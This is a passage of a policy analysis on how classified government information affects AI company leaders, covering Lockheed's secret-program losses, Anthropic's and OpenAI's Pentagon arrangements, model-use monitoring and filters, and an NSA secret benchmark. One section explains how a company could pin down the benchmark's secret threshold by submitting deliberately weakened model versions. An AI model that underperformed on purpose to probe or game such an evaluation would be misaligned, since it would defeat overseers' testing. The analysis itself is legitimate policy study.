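The four days also start only when the company decides that the incident is material. Its lawyers and executives make that decision, and they may not know that anything has happened. If the FBI tells only the head of security about a theft, the four days may never start. The company must not delay its decision unreasonably after discovering an incident, but under the *Restatement*'s exception it may not count as having discovered one. This reading follows the wording of the rules but leaves investors worse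 off than the SEC can have intended, so a court might well reject it.

### Lockheed Martin's classified losses

A company can sometimes tell investors how much a secret program is losing without revealing what the program is. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin did so in 2024 and 2025, when it lost money on a classified program in its Aeronautics division. In October 2024 it reported a loss of $80 million on the program and blamed unanticipated costs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lockheed CEO Accused of Insider Trading in Investor Lawsuit* (2025).

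In January 2025, Lockheed Martin (2025) reported that it had lost another $410 million on the program in the last quarter of 2024, bringing the program's losses for the year to about $555 million. A separate classified missile program had lost $1.4 billion in 2024. Lockheed told investors that the Aeronautics contract was fixed-price and involved "highly complex design and systems integration", that it had just completed a comprehensive review, and that more losses were possible.

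Six months later, after a second comprehensive review, Lockheed Martin announced a further loss of $950 million on the same program. This loss, together with losses on two helicopter programs, cut quarterly earnings to $1.46 a share, from $6.85 a year earlier. The shares fell almost 11% that day, their steepest drop since October 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lockheed Investor Sues After Classified Program Profit Hit* (2025).

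Investors got a fairly detailed explanation of the causes. In its report for the quarter to 28 June 2026, Lockheed Martin lists worsening software development, problems fitting the system's parts together, lessons from another program, a new test plan and design changes needed for safety. Some of those changes followed what it calls "a discrete event", which could be a crash, a failed test or something else. The program had lost about $1.8 billion in all by that date.

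Investors couldn't get the information they needed to predict the next loss. Breaking Defense's *Lockheed records $1.6B in losses* (2025) reports that Jim Taiclet, the chief executive, would not tell analysts how many years remained on the fixed-price part of the contract because that was classified. He called the program "game-changing" and expected the risk to fall over the next few years. Robert Stallard, an analyst, told investors that these assurances gave them only limited comfort, since Lockheed couldn't say how long the program would run or what was going wrong.

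Taiclet's optimism may have been justified, but no outsider could check it. One of the helicopter losses came from a Canadian program, and investors who doubted Lockheed's account of that loss could read what the Canadian government and the press had written. For the classified program, they had only Lockheed's account, and the company's first review had missed most of the problem.

Secrecy isn't to blame for all of this. Contractors also lose billions on unclassified fixed-price programs, and Taiclet attributed the second review's worse result to new problems early in 2025 and a deeper look at the assumptions. Lockheed's board has had a committee of cleared directors for classified business, so at least some directors could probably ask the questions that analysts couldn't.

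### The suits against Lockheed

Shareholders filed a class action against Lockheed in New York on 28 July 2025, six days after the announcement, and amended their complaint in January 2026. The suit covers people who bought Lockheed's securities between 23 January 2024 and 21 July 2025. The shareholders allege that the company and its senior managers made false statements about classified programs in two divisions and about the F-35 fighter. According to Bloomberg Law, they accused Lockheed in the original complaint of overstating its ability to review what its programs required and to deliver what it had promised.

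The investors can argue that Lockheed spoke too confidently about its controls, which were not classified, so they don't have to argue that it should have revealed a secret. To prove their claim, they will probably need to find out what managers knew about the program and when, but much of that evidence may be classified.

Shareholders have also brought two derivative suits against current and former Lockheed directors and managers, in federal court in Maryland in September 2025 and May 2026. The suits include claims for breach of fiduciary duty, so they come closer than any of the Delaware cases to testing how well a board oversaw a secret program. Even a clear ruling would have limited force for AI companies incorporated in Delaware, because Lockheed is a Maryland corporation. Lockheed's report for June 2026 mentions no ruling in any of the three suits, and the company does not expect them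 to cause it material harm.

Lockheed disclosed the cost without revealing the secret, but an AI company could not always do that. A contractor records a loss when it expects a contract to cost more than it will bring in, and readers learn little about the technology from the figure. Accounting rules generally require companies to expense research spending immediately, so an AI company may have little or nothing to write down when a thief copies its model's weights. The harm would come later, as a rival's cheaper product took its customers. If the company did announce a large, sudden loss in a model's value, many readers would guess that the model had been stolen.

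### Joseph Nacchio's secret contracts

One of the derivative suits accuses Taiclet of insider trading, which is trading a company's shares on important information that the public lacks. The claim is unproven, but if it reaches trial, a much older case will limit how far he can rely on secrecy.

Joseph Nacchio, who ran the Denver phone company Qwest, sold $100.8 million of its shares in 2001, shortly before the price collapsed, according to Nextgov's *Fight Over Classified-Info Trial Defense* (2007). Prosecutors charged that he had known the company was likely to miss its public revenue forecast. Qwest relied heavily on one-time sales of network capacity, and opportunities for new ones were shrinking. His finance staff had warned him of the risk. Prosecutors argued that revenue could fall $900 million, or 4.2%, short of the lowest figure Qwest had given investors. The defense put the gap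 at $300 million.

Nacchio's lawyers said he had classified information about large national security contracts that he expected Qwest to win, so he honestly believed the company would do better than others thought. On his account, he had good reason to disregard his finance staff's forecast but could not tell them why.

Prosecutors replied that Qwest earned too little from government contracts to make up for its other problems. The story also has an obvious problem, since a man who expects good news usually holds on to his shares. The defense answered that its client had wanted to diversify his investments.

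The trial judge did not let Nacchio present the classified evidence. According to 5280's *Nacchio, Qwest and NSA Warrantless Surveillance Demands*, court papers unsealed later suggest that he would also have accused the NSA of punishing Qwest for refusing to join a phone surveillance program. No court has decided whether that happened. Even if it did, it would explain Qwest's lost contracts but not his share sales.

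In 2007 a jury convicted him on 19 counts of insider trading. On appeal, the Tenth Circuit (2008) agreed with the trial judge about the secrets without deciding whether the contracts were real. The judges reasoned that an insider who has important information he can't reveal must not trade, whether the information is good or bad. They wrote that he "has violated the law in two respects, not none" if he sells after weighing secret good news against secret bad news.

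The same judges nevertheless reversed the conviction because they found that the trial judge had wrongly excluded a defense economist's testimony. The full appeals court disagreed and upheld the conviction in February 2009, according to FindLaw's *US v. Nacchio* (2009). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The rule is harsh on someone who can never disclose what he knows, but it is easy to follow. The head of security in the invented scene must not sell his shares in the AI company once he hears that a spy may be about to steal its main model. He can't defend a sale by saying that secrecy law kept him from warning the buyers. If he had scheduled automatic sales before the briefing, he could generally let them continue.

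The uncleared CEO could sell shares that afternoon without breaking the rule, because she doesn't know about the theft. If the theft later becomes public, her sale will look suspicious, and the people who could confirm that nobody had told her may not be allowed to testify. The general counsel could prevent this by forbidding all senior staff to trade for a few weeks, as companies often do before announcing results. But someone would have to ask the general counsel for the ban without giving a reason, and its timing could reveal the secret.

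## What can AI leaders learn about classified uses and tests of their models?

The public record of AI companies' secret dealings with the government contains little about spies but much more about the use and testing of models. A company can sell the government a model without learning what officials do with it or what they find when they test it.

### What Anthropic could see

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, versions made for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In its August 2026 order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how little of that use Anthropic could observe.

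Anthropic could not read the prompts that officials typed. Claude Gov had a monitor that recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the monitor could not block anything. In the commercial version, safeguards check for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. After a model was deployed, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down.

The remaining limit was Anthropic's usage policy. By January 2026, the military's version allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

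Most of these facts come from Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an interest in showing that his company could not sabotage the Pentagon. But the government offered no evidence against his account, and its lawyers relied on part of it.

Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance did not solve the problem. A cleared employee must also have a need-to-know, and checking whether the military obeys a supplier's terms does not clearly establish one.

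Customer complaints are a poor substitute for direct knowledge of how a model is used. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic heard about the refusals and worked with its partners and the agency to fix them. But an agency has much more reason to report a model that refuses too much than one that helps with something the contract forbids.

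### The question about the Venezuela raid

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* cites two sources who said the military had used Claude during the operation, not only to prepare for it. Axios could not establish what Claude had done.

In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official said that an Anthropic executive had asked an executive at Palantir, the software company through which the military was using Claude, whether the raid involved Anthropic's software. The official said the way the executive asked suggested to the Pentagon that Anthropic might disapprove because the raid had involved shooting.

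Anthropic denied this. Its spokesperson said the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". The company would not comment on whether any particular operation had used Claude.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because an executive could ask a partner how Claude had performed and mean it as a technical question, while the partner took it as a complaint. Anthropic suggested in court that there had been a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But the company also filed press reports saying that it had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the raid. Those reports are hard to reconcile with the denial, although filing an article in court does not mean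 vouching for every sentence in it.

Whatever the executive said, asking was almost the only way to check whether the contract's limits had been followed, because Anthropic couldn't see the prompts. Even then, if the executive lacked the necessary access, nobody at Palantir could lawfully have given a full answer about a classified operation.

### How the question became evidence of risk

Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, used the episode in a four-page memo dated 2 March 2026. The memo was the only analysis behind the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk under the law that Judge Lin considered.

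Michael wrote that the danger from Anthropic had grown in stages as the company insisted on limits stricter than the law, then asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", then turned hostile in the press. He thought its leaders made things worse by questioning the use of Claude during active military operations, a use he considered clearly allowed under the contract with the Pentagon's main contractor.

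He later explained the remark about an approval role by saying that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy.

If Michael's account of the meeting is right, the proposal would have been hard to carry out because whoever took the call would have needed to hear about a secret operation in progress. An uncleared executive could not have heard enough to decide, and a cleared one might not have been free to consult the researchers who knew how reliable Claude was at the task. The Pentagon also had a fair objection unrelated to secrecy, since commanders don't want to wait for a supplier's permission in the middle of a raid.

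Lin was unimpressed by Michael's use of the Venezuela question, writing that a supplier does not become a potential adversary "whenever it asks probing questions". The record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael could not point to anything Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use in the operation. Nobody disputed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the Pentagon before it acted that his company had no objection.

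### Two courts and two answers

Lin set aside one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., could review the second designation, which rests on a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The court upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026.

According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product to deny its function. The law does not require bad intentions, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it had no remote switch for turning Claude off. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. He listed the Venezuela question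 among the Pentagon's reasons and concluded that the department had ample support for its decision.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deception and subversion, and did not think it covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government disliked. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary of War's demands or risk the same label.

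Neither ruling is final. In August, the government's appeal against an earlier injunction by Lin was on hold while the parties waited for the Washington court, and no decision on that appeal appears to have followed. Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the Washington court on 13 October to reconsider. Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive branch.

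For now, executives of other AI companies have reason to be careful about asking how the military uses their models. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. No secrecy rule forbids an uncleared executive from asking a general question, but a question helped put Anthropic on a list, so some executives will presumably not ask.

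### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) presents the agreement as a better way to enforce much the same limits as Anthropic's. The company says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system.

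The model runs only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI operates and can update. OpenAI engineers with clearances work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". In return, the Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", a phrase that Anthropic had refused to accept without its two exceptions.

On 2 March, OpenAI announced extra wording that bars anyone from deliberately using the system to spy on Americans within the United States, including by tracking them with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

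| | Claude Gov before the dispute | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Company's part after delivery | Answers feedback and requests | Runs the service in the cloud |
| Monitoring | Risk scores that Anthropic could not see | Filters that OpenAI runs and can update |
| Limits on use | Two outright bans in a usage policy | All lawful purposes, with limits tied largely to law and Pentagon policy |
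| How leaders might learn of a breach | The customer or a partner tells them | A cleared employee sees signs of one |

### What a cleared researcher could tell the executives

OpenAI does not explain what its cleared staff may tell uncleared colleagues. Suppose one of its safety researchers, working on a classified network, sees that a filter has flagged a series of prompts. Military analysts seem to be asking the model to sort location records from thousands of phones in Ohio. She thinks this breaks the clause on domestic surveillance.

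1. **She has to be able to see the prompts.** Without a need-to-know for this program, she may see only that the filter raised an alarm, or nothing at all.

2. **She has to decide whether it is a breach.** The clause forbids intentional surveillance and begins with the words "consistent with applicable laws". The analysts may be looking for a foreign agent, or may have bought the records without realizing whose they were. The facts that would settle the matter could be in a legal opinion she has no right to read.

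3. **She can raise it with people who have the same access.** They might include the officials in charge of the program, another cleared OpenAI employee and perhaps a cleared company lawyer. If she suspects that the analysts have broken the law, she can also go to an inspector general. But surveillance can break a contract without breaking a law, and an inspector general may have little interest in a supplier's terms.

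4. **She needs approval before she tells the executives.** She can't describe the prompts or the program. Even a bare statement that the Pentagon has broken the surveillance clause could reveal a classified fact, namely that it is tracking people inside the country. So she must ask officials to approve an unclassified sentence.

The last step is harder for the researcher than for the head of security in the invented scene, because the researcher is asking the Pentagon to approve an accusation against itself. An agency that warns a company about a spy usually wants the company to act, so it has a reason to approve a useful sentence.

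Without that approval, she could still ask for a transfer, or recommend that OpenAI's lawyers seek a written assurance about the surveillance clause. An alert executive would guess why, so a careful researcher would check even this wording first. The executives would then suspect the reason without knowing the facts.

A cleared executive might do better, because the government could let that person see the prompts. But the executive still couldn't explain the problem to the rest of the leadership.

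### Could OpenAI then end the contract?

OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the Pentagon violated it, as any party to a contract can, though it does not expect this to happen. This right is of little use unless someone with the authority to end the contract knows about the violation. Uncleared executives would have to rely on an employee's word that the Pentagon had breached the contract, without being able to question the employee about the breach or describe it when making the accusation.

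If an AI company stopped work over a secret breach, the Pentagon would probably deny the breach, and a court might be unable to decide who was right. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *General Dynamics v. United States* in 2011, after the Navy cancelled a contract for a stealth aircraft. The builders argued that the government had caused their delays by withholding what it knew about stealth technology. The Court held that state secrets made the argument impossible to try, and left both sides where they had been when the suit began. An AI company might likewise be unable to prove that it had been entitled to stop work.

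Federal contracts also commonly require the contractor to keep working during a dispute. OpenAI has published only parts of its agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes such a clause.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI could in practice tighten its filters or switch off the service, because it runs the service itself. But under the Washington court's reading of the 2018 law, that ability could count against OpenAI. The court found a risk that Anthropic might deny the Pentagon the use of its product, even though Anthropic had no control over a model once it was in place. OpenAI could deny that use more directly. Its best defense is probably that the Pentagon agreed to the filters in advance.

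The executives could exit more quietly by declining a renewal or a new agreement. Their researcher would only need to tell them that she advised against renewing, and if they trusted her, they could act without having to prove anything. But the use that worried her could continue until the contract ran out.

### Are OpenAI's limits enforceable?

OpenAI's rule is that its models run only in the cloud. Its leaders can check this without access to any secrets, because a company knows where it has put its own weights. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons need a model on the device itself, which the agreement does not allow. This argument is persuasive for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less so for one that can query a remote server before each decision.

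The filters and the cleared staff are also better than a monitor whose scores the company can't see. They work best when a prompt shows what the user is doing. A request to choose a target for an armed drone is easy to recognize, but a request to summarize 500 messages looks the same whether or not the official has a warrant for them.

The harshest criticism came from a rival, Amodei. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that leaked to The Information, and said that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about these issues was "just straight up lies". He wrote the memorandum within hours of losing the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, so it is weak evidence.

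Critics can make a better case from the contract's wording. One clause bars OpenAI's model from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where a law, a regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon could therefore loosen this limit by changing its own policy.

OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, and that later changes would not relax it. But in the published clauses, only the directive on autonomous weapons has a date that fixes which version applies. The surveillance clauses refer to "applicable" laws and directives. The full contract may be more precise.

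Relying on cleared staff also has a weakness. The government is the customer and controls their access, so it decides who may inspect its own conduct. It could remove a researcher who raised too many objections, and the courts would be very unlikely to review the decision. OpenAI's leaders might learn only that she no longer had access.

The executives can be fairly confident about where their model runs, and somewhat confident that it refuses openly forbidden requests. They can be least confident about surveillance, because the people responsible for a breach would hold the evidence of it. It does help that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies need a separate agreement.

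### The terms other companies were offered

In mid-February 2026, Claude was still the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Axios. Google, xAI and OpenAI had supplied models for unclassified work and had agreed to lift the restrictions that apply to ordinary users. The Pentagon was negotiating with all three about classified work. An official claimed that one had already accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic.

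Any company that has signed since then was probably offered similar wording, because Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had ordered on 9 January that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, but a company that accepted the provision without the filters and cleared staff would know even less than Anthropic did. It would also have less to ask about, since a lawful use could not break its contract.

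### A benchmark that companies may not see

The government also keeps secrets about how it tests models. Before the Pentagon adopted a version of Claude, the department and outside cloud providers ran their own security tests and evaluations. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised them, and learned what the testers chose to pass on. This is normal when a customer tries out a product, but the secrecy matters more when the government is judging whether a model is dangerous.

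Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, created the voluntary testing program that the NSA's deputy director described that August. Under it, the NSA uses a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models, to help decide which models to designate as "covered".

There are good reasons to keep such a benchmark secret. The tasks may reveal which computer systems the NSA can break into, or which American ones it considers weak. Secrecy also makes the scores more trustworthy, because a company can't train its model on questions it has never seen.

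To fix a dangerous model, a company's engineers need to know which tasks it completed and how far it exceeded the threshold. They don't learn either if the NSA tells them only that it has designated the model. A cleared employee might be allowed to see the results but would have to work with uncleared engineers without telling them what to change.

Over time, a company can estimate the NSA's threshold for designating a model. Suppose the NSA doesn't designate a version that scores 62 on the company's own test of hacking ability, but designates the next version, which scores 70. If the NSA's test measures similar things, its threshold corresponds to a score between 62 and 70. A company that could submit deliberately weakened versions could estimate the threshold much more precisely, since each well-chosen submission would halve the remaining range. Seven submissions would narrow a 100-point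 scale to less than one point. An agency that wants to keep its threshold secret therefore has a reason to limit the number of submissions, even from companies that only want to be careful.

A designation is also hard to interpret without the benchmark's error rates. Suppose a chief executive thinks there is a 20% chance that her new model could help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack. The secret benchmark flags 90% of the models that could. If it also flags 10% of harmless models, a designation should raise her estimate to about 69%. If it flags 40% of them, the estimate should rise only to 36%. She might delay the launch in the first case and add a few safeguards in the second, but she would receive the same designation in both.

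### How nuclear tests became a filter

One set of secret tests did produce something that uncleared staff could use. Anthropic had unusual difficulty finding out whether Claude could help somebody build a nuclear weapon. The government treats nuclear weapon designs as classified under the Atomic Energy Act even when a private person works them out, so the company's researchers could not simply ask Claude for a design and check whether it was right.

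From April 2024, specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, tested Claude for Anthropic. They later gave the company a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about making a weapon from one about reactors, medicine or arms control. They wrote the list so that Anthropic's ordinary technical staff could see it.

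The staff used the list to write several hundred artificial prompts, some dangerous and some harmless, and built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into the two groups. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught about 95% of the dangerous prompts in a preliminary test without flagging any harmless ones. The company then began using it on real conversations.

This resembles a tear line. The agency kept the weapon designs and its test results to itself and gave the company only what it needed to act. This worked partly because the filter has to detect a person's intent, and many signs of intent are not secret. A filter for a secret hacking technique might be harder to describe without revealing the technique.

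The figures provide limited reassurance. If half of the 300 prompts were harmless, a perfect score on those 150 would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%. At a 2% rate, a million harmless conversations about nuclear topics would produce 20,000 false alarms. Anthropic's uncleared staff can measure how well the filter follows the list, but not whether the list is complete. If the agency left out a warning sign because it was too revealing, the filter could miss the conversations that matter most, and the test would not show it.

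The arrangement also depended on good relations between Anthropic and the government. In early March 2026, after Trump's order against Anthropic, the nuclear agency told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used the company's AI and sent Anthropic stop-work orders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The order does not specify whether this included the weapons testing. Lin blocked Trump's order on 26 March. If the agency had stopped testing permanently, Anthropic could have kept the filter, but nobody with access to the secrets would have checked whether newer models had made it out of date.

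### What a release decision rests on

An executive deciding whether to release a model will have her own company's test results and perhaps a government designation that she can't examine. The two are most useful when they agree. If the company's tests suggest that the model is dangerous, the lack of an NSA designation should not reassure her, since the government's benchmark may not cover the danger her staff found.

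An AI company's leader faces a harder decision when her own tests find nothing worrying and the NSA designates the model anyway. The agency may know of an attack that her staff have never thought of, or its benchmark may flag models too easily. She can respond with steps that make sense in either case, such as releasing the model first to a small group of vetted customers, watching its use more closely and asking the agency for a list of warning signs like the one for nuclear weapons. A short delay costs the company relatively little, but few boards would cancel a model that cost billions of dollars to train because of a test whose questions, threshold and error rates they did not know.

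She also has to be careful about what she tells the public. "The government has tested this model" would be true even if the tests had gone badly, but customers will tend to assume that the model passed, and her staff may not be free to say how it did.

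## Which arrangements would reduce the conflict, and at what cost?

In March 2025, almost a year before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became public, AI companies were asking the White House for classified warnings. They did not propose a way for their leaders to use those warnings.

### What companies and security advocates have asked for

When the White House was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan, a national policy on the technology, Anthropic (2025) asked for classified and unclassified channels between leading labs and intelligence agencies, and for faster clearances for "industry professionals". It wanted the channels to resemble the centers through which companies in the same critical industry exchange warnings. That arrangement would suit warnings about a new hacking technique, which threatens every lab, but not a report that an engineer had been recruited as a spy, because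 no lab would want its competitors to hear it.

In OpenAI's submission, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), asked for classified intelligence on threats including Chinese economic espionage, as part of a voluntary partnership open to start-ups as well as large labs. He also asked for facility clearances to be granted faster, writing that they could take a year or longer.

Neither company discussed which of its people should see the intelligence. Anthropic's "industry professionals" could mean chief executives or only their security staff. OpenAI's request would require clearing at least one leader, because a company with a facility clearance must have a cleared senior management official. But Lehane wanted those clearances so that labs could build models for national security agencies. A start-up with no such work would have trouble getting anyone cleared through the contractor system.

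Writers who want much tighter security have concentrated on researchers. Situational Awareness proposes that all research staff hold clearances and work in rooms built for handling secrets, with information strictly divided among them. Aschenbrenner accepts that this would slow research. He argues that a 10% slowdown might hurt one lab against its rivals, but the country would be better off if every lab accepted it. His list of measures does not mention chief executives or directors, so a lab could follow it and still have researchers who are not allowed to explain their results to the chief executive.

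*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes sorting models by risk and having the government treat the riskiest ones, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Arnold, a political scientist, made this proposal despite having written about the harms of excessive government secrecy. "Personnel" would need federal vetting and clearances, but the paper does not specify whether that term includes executives and directors. If it does, an uncleared CEO could lose lawful access to her own company's product.

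His plan could also have an advantage he does not discuss. Today, a cleared CEO may have no need-to-know for a report about a spy who wants her company's commercial model, because protecting that model is not a government task. If the government classified the model, protecting it would become a government task, and she might then have a need-to-know.

The SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, has a different approach. SL5, or Security Level 5, means security good enough for a lab that a foreign state has made a priority target. In the talk *Security*, the group's co-leader, Thiergart (2025), argued that US clearances are too slow for AI companies and that strict compartments would reduce productivity too much. She also thought the labs could not replace the many non-citizens in important technical jobs, and wanted new forms of vetting that they could pass.

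In its standard, the task force proposes graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls, according to Just Security. The same article cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many may now be citizens, but requiring all researchers to hold clearances would probably still exclude a lot of people.

Thiergart's approach also gives leaders evidence they can read, because the company does its own vetting and monitoring. That evidence can't replace an agency's report about what a foreign intelligence officer said in a meeting abroad. When an agency gives such a warning, the company still needs a rule about which leaders may hear it, or a way for leaders to act without hearing it.

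### Clearing the chief executive and the chair

The most obvious remedy is to get clearances for the CEO and the board chair. If the agency also agreed that they needed to know about the engineer, the CEO could question the head of security about the evidence, and the chair could question her decision. At a company with a facility clearance, both are probably cleared already.

This would help the CEO in the invented scene, but only if the agency put her on the list for any compartment involved. She would also have to report foreign travel and contacts for as long as she held the clearance, a burden for someone who sells products around the world. And she still couldn't explain her decision to the other directors.

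A recent case at Nvidia suggests that a clearance may achieve little. Slashdot's *Huang Says He Had Security Clearance But Did Not Report His Affair* (2026), which quotes The New York Times, reports that Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators that he has held a federal clearance and that he did not report his contact with a woman whom officials reportedly suspected of spying for China. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call his failure to report the contact a seeming violation of his clearance.

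Yet Huang also testified that officials never warned him about her, DiMolfetta and Croxton report. If so, his clearance failed to ensure that he told the government about the relationship or that officials told him about their suspicion. This is only suggestive, because it is unclear what level of clearance he had or whether he held it throughout the relationship.

The officials may have had a good reason for their silence. If an agency suspects somebody close to the CEO, the CEO may be the worst person to tell. Clearing the CEO therefore works least well when the threat is closest to the top of the company. Clearing the board chair would partly solve this, because the agency could go to the chair instead, unless the chair is the CEO or a close friend of the CEO.

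### A cleared committee of the board

A board could also choose two or three directors to hold clearances and act on secret warnings on its behalf. BAE's American subsidiary has a committee of this kind. These directors would have no imminent project deadline to meet, and the board could give them the power to overrule the CEO. If she rejected a request to protect the model, the head of security could lawfully tell these directors why he had made it.

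Directors meet too rarely to manage access to a computer cluster, so somebody else would have to handle the first few hours. The larger worry is that the committee could end up making decisions the rest of the board can't evaluate. If it asks for $40 million and can't explain what the money is for, the other directors have to approve the request on trust or refuse it, the same choice the CEO originally faced over a smaller sum.

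The board can limit this problem by deciding in advance how much the committee may spend and which steps it may order without a vote. It can also ask for yearly unclassified totals of warnings received and money spent. If the exact totals are sensitive, the agency might approve ranges.

OpenAI may appear to have such a committee already. In June 2024 it appointed Paul Nakasone to its board and its Safety and Security Committee. He had retired that February as head of the NSA and US Cyber Command. From that September, the committee's other three members were a computer science professor, the chief executive of Quora and a former general counsel of Sony.

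No public evidence shows that Nakasone's seat works this way. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that he has current access to classified information, or that the committee receives any. Even if he had access, unless the board had authorized him to act alone, he would have to persuade other committee members who, as far as the public knows, would not be allowed to hear his reasons.

His experience is still useful. He can judge whether a request from the head of security sounds like one an agency would make, and he presumably knows whom to call if it doesn't. But that makes him an expert adviser to uncleared directors, a role any director with a similar career could fill.

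### Briefing one person for one decision

Agencies can already give executives a short read-in, like the one the FBI gave bank executives in 2013, which avoids most of the delay. The FBI agent would return with permission to brief the CEO only about this engineer. The CEO would sign a nondisclosure agreement, read the report, ask questions for half an hour and decide.

But the agency chooses what she reads. An official who wants the engineer left in place could show her the evidence for waiting and leave out a report that the engineer plans to copy the weights on Friday. She has probably never read an intelligence report before, so she may not notice that anything is missing. She could reduce this risk by bringing the head of security, who has read many, and a second engineer who can estimate how much the suspect could take. The agency would probably accept the head of security but might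 well refuse the second engineer, since every additional person puts the source in more danger.

Like a CEO with a full clearance, she still couldn't tell her directors why she had acted.

### Making agencies write something leaders can read

Agencies are currently allowed to leave counterintelligence information out of tear lines, an exception that covers most warnings about recruited employees. Congress or the Director of National Intelligence could end that exception for threats to leading AI models and let a company's cleared team ask for a tear line directly.

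The rule should also require agencies to state the thief's aim, the likely timing and how confident they are in the assessment, but not necessarily the thief's name. Unlike a clearance, a tear line can reach a Canadian chief executive, the general counsel and the whole board, and the directors can later show it to a court.

The same duty could cover the government's secret tests of models. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the White House would not publish even the framework for its voluntary testing program. An agency could keep the test questions secret and still tell a company in one sentence whether its model had caused concern by finding software flaws or by exploiting them.

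Intelligence officials would have good reason to object, because a foreign service with an agent inside the company might also read the tear line and then start looking for the informant. Officials required to write tear lines might make them too vague to be useful, or stop warning the company at all.

An exception that let a senior official refuse to issue a tear line would solve part of this problem. The official would have to give written reasons to the agency's inspector general and report the number of refusals to Congress. An agency could then protect a vulnerable source, but it couldn't withhold tear lines out of habit. The rule would help much less with warnings that never reach the company, because nobody there would know to ask for a tear line.

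### Agreeing on the response before the warning

The CEO could also agree to certain steps while nobody is under suspicion. The head of security, the board and the agency would help her write a short list, perhaps like this:

- **Blue:** for 14 days, two people must approve every copy of the weights.
- **Amber:** one named person loses access to the weights for 14 days.
- **Red:** for 72 hours, nobody may copy the weights out of the training cluster, though training continues.

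When a warning arrives, the head of security sends a color and, for amber, a name. The CEO's staff carry out the step without asking why. This is reasonable for small, reversible steps, but not for anything as expensive as halting training.

An amber alert would still point to the engineer unless the company regularly removed people for other reasons. Suppose 60 people can copy the weights. About once a month, on irregular dates, the company suspends access for five of them, usually chosen by lot, for two weeks. If a warning comes, the head of security includes the suspect in the next five, bringing the date forward if necessary. Over two years, colleagues would see 120 removals, only one of which was deliberate. Without other clues, a colleague who guessed that a particular removal was deliberate would have less than a 1% chance of being right. The suspect would have little reason to flee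 and, if innocent, would keep his reputation.

Under the rotation, the 60 people would lose about 4% of their time with access, which is less than the 10% slowdown Aschenbrenner was prepared to accept for research as a whole. The company would have to cover for those who were away, which might be difficult in a team of three.

The agency has to approve the colors too, because even a color may reveal that a classified warning exists. Practice alerts would reduce this risk, because the CEO couldn't be sure that any given alert was real.

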